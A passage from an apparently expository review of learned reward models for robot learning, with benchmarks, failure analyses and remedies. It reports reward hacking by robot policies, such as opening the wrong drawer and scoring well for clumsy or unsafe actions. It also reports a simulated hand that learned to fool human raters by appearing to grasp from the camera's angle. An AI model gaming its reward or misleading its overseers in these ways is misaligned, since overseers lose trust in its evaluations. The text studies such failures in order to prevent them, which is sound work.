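Most of the training data came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, nearly all successful, so it contained few failures. Lee and colleagues gave a grade of 5 to the demonstrations they used, then created failures from them in two ways. They cut some videos short, so that the robot appeared to stop partway. They also kept some videos whole and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success for "place the pepper on the shelf" and a failure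 for "clean the pot". OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the false instructions, a small Qwen model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the resulting grades.

Real failures came from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies on tasks of their own choosing and score them from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted these scores to the five grades. These human-scored attempts made up only 16% of the training examples (7,337 of 45,072).

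People checked only the test set. One annotator reviewed each example and rejected it if the grade looked unjustified, which left 2,831 examples. The annotators saw the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, which may have made them more likely to agree. The procedure probably also favoured GPT-5 mini when it was tested on these examples. It came second of 22 models with an average error of 0.69 grades, behind the larger of the RoboReward models (0.67) and ahead of GPT-5 (0.81), which is larger than GPT-5 mini.

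Leaving the manufactured failures out of training raised the smaller model's average error on the whole test set from 0.85 to 1.45 grades. On the RoboArena episodes, which people had scored, the error barely changed (0.81 with the failures and 0.80 without). Lee and colleagues point out that RoboArena uses only one type of robot, so it can't test how well the model handles others. But the failures in the rest of the test set were manufactured the same way as those in training, so much of the benefit of training on them may be limited to that kind of failure.

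The test on a real arm is more convincing because the failures came from the robot's own attempts. The same policy was trained on two tasks that were not in RoboReward's training data, with a reward at the end of each episode. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
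| Person, success or failure | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Although Google trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for robotics, it gave a 5 to an episode in which the drawer stayed shut and a 2 to one in which the robot opened it. RoboReward closed most of the gap to the human rewards, and with 20 trials per task the remaining difference could be chance. The person had to label at least 86 episodes per task, since practice lasted 6,000 steps and no episode was longer than 70. This labeling takes an hour or two at most, so avoiding it matters mainly to someone who wants to teach many tasks.

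Lee and colleagues also found in simulation that more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Metz and colleagues had found no reliable link, but the two studies used different measures and tasks. Lee and colleagues tested three tasks and mostly successive versions of one model, so their result may not hold between different designs.

### Robometer: progress, success and comparisons together

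In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) aimed to score every moment of an attempt instead of giving one grade at the end, and to learn from failed attempts that nobody had graded. They collected over a million recordings of 21 types of robot, along with videos of people, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce three outputs.

The first output is progress. In a successful demonstration of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so the midpoint counts as half done whatever the robot is doing. Unlike in reward sketching, nobody draws a progress curve. The second output is success, with the last frame labelled as a success and all earlier ones as not yet successful. Both kinds of label are meaningless for a failed attempt, which may have made no progress or nearly finished before dropping the object.

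Failures enter mainly through the third output, which predicts which of two videos shows the task done better. The program makes up the pairs itself:

- It pairs a demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task and labels the demonstration as better. If both videos have a progress score, the higher one wins.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks, picks one of the two instructions, and labels the matching video as better. The other video gets a progress of 0 throughout.
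- It pairs part of a demonstration with a version that runs backwards for some or all of its length, with progress labels that fall as the frames rewind.

The total loss is the sum of the three parts:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_comparison

In Christiano and colleagues' method, each comparison directly changed the predicted rewards. Robometer predicts comparisons with a separate output, so training on them can improve the progress scores only through the parts of the network that both outputs share.

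Training on comparisons does seem to improve the model's rankings. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested versions of the model on recordings from places and cameras that were not in the training data. They measured Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. With progress and success labels alone, τ was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, even without failed attempts, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 would mean that the model ranked 82% of the pairs correctly.

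This required little new human labelling. The researchers watched ten recordings from each source to find when the task ended, because operators often stop recording late. Otherwise, they relied on the original recordings' existing success and failure labels and on the human scores from RoboArena.

A general-purpose policy with a 20% success rate practised on a real arm for up to 45 minutes. Robometer supplied the rewards and determined when each episode ended, while a person only reset the scene. The success rate rose to 85%, compared with 55% when the smaller RoboReward model replaced Robometer. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. In offline training on a mixture of good and poor recordings,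 robots succeeded about 2.4 times as often with Robometer's rewards as with those of the best alternative.

Each model does better on its own team's benchmark. On RoboReward's test, the average error is 0.67 grades for RoboReward and 0.75 for Robometer. On Robometer's ranking test, Robometer scores about 0.65 and RoboReward 0.47. The robot experiments compared each model only with alternatives that its own team had chosen and set up.

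### Rating noise in the pooled labels

These models no longer need ratings for each new task, but they still learn the noise in the ratings they were trained on. If each of the five grades for RoboArena scores covers 20 points, two evaluators who give the same attempt 58 and 62 put it in different grades. A good attempt becomes a 3 if the evaluator is habitually strict and a 5 if the evaluator is generous. Unlike a fixed conversion from scores to grades, White and colleagues' method corrects for this by fitting class boundaries to each person's ratings.

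FLORA, a set of models from the chip company Nvidia, pools labels on a larger scale. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026) trained its reward model on open datasets, licensed datasets and recordings labelled by their own annotators. The outcome of every episode is graded on one scale from 1 (complete failure) to 5 (complete success). To get a continuous reward, FLORA averages the grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. If the model gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the average is 4.4 and the reward is (4.4 − 1)/4 = 0.85, which lies between the rewards for a certain 4 (0.75) and a certain 5 (1). If the probabilities reflect disagreement among raters, the reward averages over that disagreement, but it keeps any bias that the datasets share.

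FLORA has the lowest average error reported on RoboReward's test, 0.40 grades, compared with 0.55 for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. The advantage comes from partly completed tasks. In one example, a robot toppled a bottle without knocking it off the table. FLORA matched the reference grade of 3, while Astra gave a 1. A strict person might also give a 1, so FLORA's lower error may come partly from having learned this test's conventions. Astra did better on Robometer's ranking test, where only the order matters (0.82 against 0.72).

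Comparisons can reveal some of the errors in pooled scores. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score and compare the same robot videos. In 20% of the pairs, the model preferred the video it had scored lower. Comparisons by several models agreed better with experts' rankings than the models' scores did, so the researchers kept the comparisons and edited the scores.

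Suppose the comparisons rank four attempts from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The program uses a standard method called isotonic regression to find the smallest change, measured by squared differences, that stops the scores from falling along the ranking. It replaces the out-of-order 3 and 2 with their average, 2.5, and rounds up, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5. The method needs a consistent ranking, so experts relabelled the groups (fewer than 1%) in which the comparisons formed a cycle.

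No pair conflicts after editing, but the method guarantees this because two equal scores never count as a conflict. In the example, it removed the contradiction by discarding the difference between the two middle attempts. If a comparison was wrong, the method will distort a correct score to fit it. It also doesn't detect errors that GPT-5 mini makes in both formats.

The better evidence is that a model trained on the edited labels improved. It scored 78.0% on the researchers' combined test, level with GPT-5 mini (78.1%) and about ten points above the smaller RoboReward model. However, RoboReward had trained only on scores, while the new model had also learned to compare videos and judge answers about them. The new model's scores and comparisons were consistent in 71.9% of test cases, against 57.3% for RoboReward, but they still conflicted in the rest even though its training labels had no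 conflicts.

### Success or failure, once per episode

Some of this noise disappears if people give the coarsest possible rating, success or failure. Leng and colleagues note that a person usually labels each episode this way when training on real robots, and cite Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6. The two annotators in *PROVE* rarely disagreed on such judgments.

π∗0.6 uses a second model to identify which actions in an episode helped. Liang, Lin and colleagues describe this model as learning to predict the return that will follow from each moment. Suppose that every step subtracts 1 point and a failure subtracts another 100. The return is then −30 at a moment 30 steps before success and −130 at a moment 30 steps before failure. After many episodes, the model can predict the average return from similar moments.

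The program then compares what happened with what the model predicted. If the prediction is −60 at one moment and −40 ten steps later, the robot has lost 10 points and is predicted to lose 40 more. The total of −50 is 10 points better than the original prediction. This difference is the advantage, the quantity that people were supposed to supply with every button press in COACH. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the program marks the action as good. The policy trains with these marks as an extra input, so it learns to distinguish good actions from the rest and can then be set to produce good ones.

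Labeling is easy, but a person still has to watch every episode, or at least the end of each one. Leng and colleagues suggest that an outcome model such as theirs could supply the labels instead.

### Testing 27 evaluators on the same videos

To compare such models independently, Liang, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,117 videos of real robots carrying out 52 tasks. The robots ran learned policies, so their failures occurred naturally. Annotators reviewed each episode frame by frame and marked when the robot achieved part of the task, failed or undid earlier work. A fixed rule turned these marks into a score over time, which falls when the robot undoes earlier work. The researchers tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

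The best evaluators were good at choosing between whole episodes. For each task, the researchers checked whether the episode with the highest final score was also the most complete. This was true for at least three quarters of tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol, FLORA and a model called Jev 1.14, compared with fewer than half for a random choice. The tenth of episodes that GPT-6.1 Sol, Robometer or RoboReward scored highest contained about twice the usual share of fully completed ones, which is useful for selecting good recordings for training.

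Scores within an episode were much less reliable. The researchers tested whether each evaluator could detect if the task had moved forward or back between moments one second apart. The table gives results for five evaluators with a single camera view. VLAC-Cut is a specialised model trained on recordings that include setbacks and recoveries. The last two columns give a combined score from 0 to 1 for detecting both directions, one with a clear view of the task and the other with a poorer view of the same moments.

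| Evaluator | Ranking of final scores (τ) | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real | Clear view | Poorer view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.70 | 24% | 74% | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| FLORA | 0.57 | 47% | 17% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Robometer | 0.47 | 26% | 18% | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward | 0.31 | 4% | 21% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.26 | 27% | 28% | 0.59 | 0.56 |

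FLORA detected the most setbacks of these five, but for each real one it also reported nearly five that had not happened. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most changes within an episode. VLAC-Cut was the best specialised model on setbacks when precision and detection are combined. However, it gave a final score typical of completed episodes to at least half of the failed episodes in which the robot went through the right motions without the intended effect or broke a condition in the instruction.

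Showing GPT-6.1 Sol only two moments at a time raised the share of setbacks it detected from 24% to 36%, but only 33% of the setbacks it reported were real.

The models' scores mostly followed how much of the episode had elapsed. In episodes where the robot undid some of its progress or never finished, the scores of nearly two thirds of the models usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. General-purpose models were fairly good at detecting a dropped object, but they rarely detected an object neatly put in the wrong place. Specialised models identified wrong placements more often, though none identified more than half. People can make a similar mistake, as when raters gave high marks to a robot that made tea without a cup.

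A common test of reward models hides this weakness. It measures how closely scores rise with time in successful videos, and Robometer (0.94) and FLORA (0.996) both report high scores. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a model could score a perfect 1 by tracking only elapsed time and ignoring the video. RoboReward scored 0.81 on the new benchmark's version of the test while missing 96% of the setbacks. Training labels such as t/T also encourage models to confuse time with progress, because the two always advance together in a successful demonstration.

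These errors matter more when a policy is trained on the score at each timestep than when scores are used only to choose between finished episodes, because the policy can learn to exploit them.

More than a third of the single camera views showed too little to judge the task fully, and nearly every evaluator did worse with such a view. When the camera showed nothing relevant, most models that compared two moments still reported progress. None of the evaluators could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment, because they had no "can't tell" option like the one Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors. The test therefore doesn't show whether they would have used such an option correctly.

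Adding camera views helped some models. Robo-Dopamine compares two moments and takes each camera's images separately. One 4-billion-parameter version of it improved from 0.48 to 0.57 on the combined score when it received the other views. FLORA, which received all the views tiled into one picture, did slightly worse than with a single camera.

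## What happens when a robot optimises a learned reward

The evaluators in Liang, Lin and colleagues' benchmark scored videos that already existed. In training, a robot keeps producing new behaviour, and the algorithm reinforces whatever scores highest. If the reward model overrates something the robot can do, the robot tends to find it. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly under the training reward but fails the intended task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a learned reward with many inputs may be vulnerable to hacking if its values are far too high along even one of them.

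### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a robot can do a task in 100 equally good ways, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The model is right on average, but it overrates the behaviour with the highest score by an average of about 2.5, because that behaviour is the one with the largest positive error.

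This error grows as the algorithm tries more behaviours, averaging about 1.0 for the best of four and 3.9 for the best of 10,000. A reward model therefore has to be more accurate for training a policy than for picking the best of a few finished episodes, as Liang, Lin and colleagues also argue.

In practice, some behaviours really are better than others. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 behaviours scores about 3.5 above average. Half of that is real improvement and half is error.

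The errors are also larger for unfamiliar behaviour. Suppose all 100 behaviours are equally good. Ninety resemble attempts that people have rated, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other ten resemble nothing that people have rated, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. One of those ten will then get the highest score about 95% of the time. Testing the learned reward on more attempts like the rated ones would not reveal this problem, because it would measure only the small errors.

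More ratings can reduce these errors if people have rated too few attempts like the ones the policy now makes. They help much less if the video misleads the raters or if raters can't judge the outcome at all.

### Accurate reward models that taught the wrong thing

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models that predicted comparisons almost perfectly but still produced bad policies. They used simulated robots that reached for a target, fed a person with a spoon or scratched an itch on a person's arm. They generated attempts of varying quality by replacing anywhere from none to all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. A program then compared every pair among 324 attempts according to the task's true reward, which gave 52,326 error-free comparisons per task.

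The researchers tested each reward model on 1,770 comparisons of new attempts made in the same way. They then trained policies on the learned reward and on the true one, with three runs of each.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

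In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failed policy an average return of 45.0 and a policy that reached the target only 3.4. The training algorithm was not at fault, because it had correctly found behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

The reward models had learned to reward features that merely accompany good behaviour. In nearly all the feeding attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so moving it towards the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward that movement, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the joints happened to move slightly faster in good attempts, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

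Collecting more comparisons of the same kind of attempts mainly helped with feeding. When the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, success went from 6% to 60% for feeding, from 4% to 10% for reaching and from 0% to 1% for scratching. Removing features that did not affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, improved reaching considerably, but someone has to know which features those are.

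When a simulated rater got about 3% of comparisons wrong, the policies performed far worse than with error-free answers. The usual test, which measures how well a reward model predicts new comparisons, did not reveal the problem, because the reward models trained on noisy answers scored at least as well. Tien and colleagues chose tasks on which they knew this kind of failure occurred, so their results show how it happens but not how common it is. Their reward models were also small networks that received lists of measurements instead of video.

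### The wrong drawer

Large reward models trained on video have similar weaknesses. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer supplying the reward. They counted how often the robot instead pulled out the upper drawer, which started partly open. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the simulator's record of task completion. They also ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials per row.

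| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| True task completion | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Judged by success rate alone, training on Robometer would have appeared to work. RoboReward had the same effect in simulation, raising success by 6 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 12. Robometer's developers had already seen RoboReward reinforce wrong-object behaviour, but in their experiment the harm showed up as a lower success rate.

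Robometer also passed the standard accuracy test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

A wrong-drawer failure doesn't have to outscore a success to become more common. Luo and colleagues explain this with the same kind of weighting that Daniel and colleagues used to update the robot hand's policy. When an algorithm maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the old policy, the best new policy makes each behaviour with score r more or less frequent according to

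new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(r / η)

where a larger η means a smaller change. The table applies this to the drawer with η = 0.5, treating every episode as if it had the average score for its outcome.

| Outcome | Before | Average score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Both drawer outcomes become more common because they score well above the overall average of 0.32, and they replace the failures that score below it. These figures are close to the training results.

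Stopping earlier or making smaller updates only slows the problem down. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the robot opened the wrong drawer more often as its policy moved further from the original, at every point they checked. Much stronger optimisation eventually reduced success too. When training could only choose among 24 fixed movement patterns, one algorithm settled on the highest-scoring ones, and wrong-drawer openings largely replaced correct ones.

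### Clumsy and unsafe behaviour that scores well

A robot can also act on the right object and still do the job badly. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human judgments of real robots from RoboArena. The models were a small network trained on successful demonstrations and altered copies of them, GPT-5 with a prompt, and a vision-language model trained to estimate progress. They put pairs of attempts in the same order as people 72% to 77% of the time on picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% of the time on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%.

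These figures count errors in both directions, so the evidence that the models' rewards were too high comes from individual videos. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid struck the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another, two of the models kept raising their scores while a robot spilled nuts beside the plate. Tian and colleagues did not train any policies on these rewards.

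*SOLE-R1* (2026) did train policies, and reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, robots failed mainly through reward hacking. Some of the errors came from rewarding robots for being close to the goal. Lee and colleagues found a similar error in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave a full score to an episode that ended with the toy monkey held above the towel instead of placed on it. This may help explain why the robot trained on that model's scores succeeded at the task in only 10% of trials.

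A person watching these videos could identify the mistakes, so more human ratings of such failures should help, provided the reward model is trained on them.

### When the video misleads the rater

In a 2017 experiment, OpenAI used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object. This looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, so the people judging the video were fooled and preferred these attempts.

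The error was in people's answers, so this reward model may have predicted those answers perfectly. The raters shared a bias, as they did when they gave a robot high marks for making tea without a cup, so adding more raters who watched from the same camera would probably not have corrected the error. But here training also made the misleading behaviour more common. This can happen without the robot intending to deceive anyone. If some failed grasps look successful by accident and raters approve of them, the algorithm will reinforce whatever made them look that way.

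OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene. These made depth easier to judge, so the raters could do the same task correctly.

### When nobody can judge the outcome from the video

Raters can't reliably judge some outcomes from video. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor torques from the standard simulated tasks they used, because people watching the robot can't see torque and their comparisons couldn't be expected to reflect it. The care robot that pressed on a patient with over 3 kilonewtons is a more serious case. Raters could have watched many more videos of it without learning how hard it was pressing.

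To keep a robot from using too much force when it folds a towel, a force sensor and a written limit would work better than any number of ratings. Tian and colleagues discuss written criteria as an alternative to learned rewards. Written criteria are easier to check, but engineers have struggled to extend them to the full range of real tasks, so the two may work best together. A learned reward can score whether the towel looks neatly folded, while a rule limits the force.

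The opposite problem occurs when the rater can see the outcome but the reward model's inputs don't include it. Tien and colleagues tested this in the feeding task by removing the information about where the food went from those inputs. The comparisons still took spilled food into account, but success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth after spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this information. More comparisons would not have supplied it, but another sensor or camera might have.

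Missing sensors don't explain all of the errors in Tian and colleagues' videos, however. They point out that people judged the same behaviour accurately without feeling any forces.

### Fresh ratings during training

The most direct remedy for unfamiliar behaviour is to keep rating what the robot currently does. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and the policies sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. A program had supplied the comparisons, so human error was not the cause. On DeepMind's robot arm, two or three rounds of new sketches were usually enough to correct the behaviour that the first reward models had overrated.

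But fresh ratings don't always work. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues sampled ten attempts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with all the older attempts, and updated both the reward model and the policy. By the end, the reward model still predicted comparisons well but the policy still performed poorly, possibly because they kept adjusting a model that had already learned the wrong features instead of training a new one. Fresh ratings also can't correct errors that raters keep making. OpenAI's method collected new comparisons throughout training, and the simulated hand still learned movements that misled the people judging it.

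The choice of which attempts people rate also matters. Several of the earlier methods request a rating when the reward model's prediction is uncertain, but a prediction can have low uncertainty and still be wrong, even for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a program that generates imaginary behaviour with the highest predicted reward and asks a person about it before the robot acts. In a two-dimensional navigation task, this sharply reduced how often the reward model classified neutral or unsafe positions as good. Models trained with the other methods incorrectly rewarded continuing past the goal, much as the feeding robot's model rewarded moving the spoon past the mouth. Using this method on a physical robot would require a simulator that can produce such behaviour realistically.

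### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

Another approach is to subtract a penalty when the reward model is uncertain. In the earlier example, with 90 familiar behaviours and ten unfamiliar ones, suppose the program subtracts from each score twice the standard deviation of its error. The best familiar behaviour then scores about 0.2 on average and the best unfamiliar one about −0.9, so the program usually chooses a familiar behaviour. This works only if the program has a good estimate of its own error.

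Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty. They trained a classifier to distinguish the rated attempts from a trained policy's behaviour, and reduced the reward by the classifier's estimate of how much the two differed. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and the policies did even worse. The classifier stayed fixed during policy training, so the robot could exploit its errors as well as the reward model's. They did not test the more direct penalty, based on how much several reward models disagree, and they suspect that other versions of the penalty could succeed.

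Tian and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a model trained only on successes has no data for estimating how often it will mistake a failure for a success, so its stated uncertainty may be far too low.

Even a perfect measure of familiarity would not have solved the drawer problem, because the robot already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before training. In the formula above, the penalty for leaving the old policy limits how fast such failures increase, but they still increase as long as they score above average.

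### More views

More cameras can help both the rater and the reward model. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested five models that take each camera's images separately. A main camera with a poor view plus two other cameras gave better results than a single camera with a good view. The models' answers still depended on which camera's images came first, so they had not fully combined the views.

These tests used recorded videos and did not train a policy against the combined views, so they don't show whether a policy could still find a position that looks right from every camera. Adding views also doesn't help with outcomes that no camera can show, such as force.

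### Examples of bad behaviour

Tian and colleagues argue that robot datasets mainly lack recorded failures, because they consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They tested this by adding examples to GPT-5's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved GPT-5's agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as pushing and picking up objects, but not on the hardest ones.

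For tool use and pouring, the model also needed an example of how the reward should change over time when a robot fails. Nobody had drawn these reward curves, so the researchers had GPT-5 score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference. Using the worse attempt's curve as an example improved agreement by about 10%. The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so someone would first have to collect failures for each new task.

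Robometer's developers found that adding failures to its training data widened the average gap between its final scores for successes and failures from 0.24 to 0.32 on recordings from new settings. In two simulated tasks, policies also learned faster with a version trained on failures.

Robometer gave nearly the same score to opening either drawer, even though it had trained on failed attempts and on videos of the wrong task. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene, because the mistake can then be recognised only by comparing the video with the instruction.

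### Checking a reward before training on it

Luo and colleagues also turned their explanation into a test that requires far fewer human labels than training:

1. The robot runs its original policy, and a person labels each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
2. The reward model scores the same episodes.
3. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they could replace, training will probably make them more common.

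The test took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It predicted correctly in all nine experiments, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. In one task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a similar cube nearby. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The test predicted trouble only when the wrong cube was in the favoured position. In that arrangement, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In both other arrangements, they fell from 18% to zero.

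The test can detect only failures that someone has thought to label and that the original policy already produces. Training can create new behaviour, which the test can't cover.

Luo and colleagues found a label-free fix for wrong-object failures in simulation. After each episode, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and scores them with Robometer. A robot no longer gains from opening the upper drawer, because the new images show that drawer in its starting position. With this reward, success in the drawer task rose by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 2, about the same as with the true reward. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials, compared with 24% for policies trained on the ordinary Robometer reward.

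A simpler rule that cancelled the reward whenever any other object moved failed, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't be used when a robot trains on real hardware. It also leaves the named object where the robot put it, so it would not correct a reward model that overrates a careless placement.
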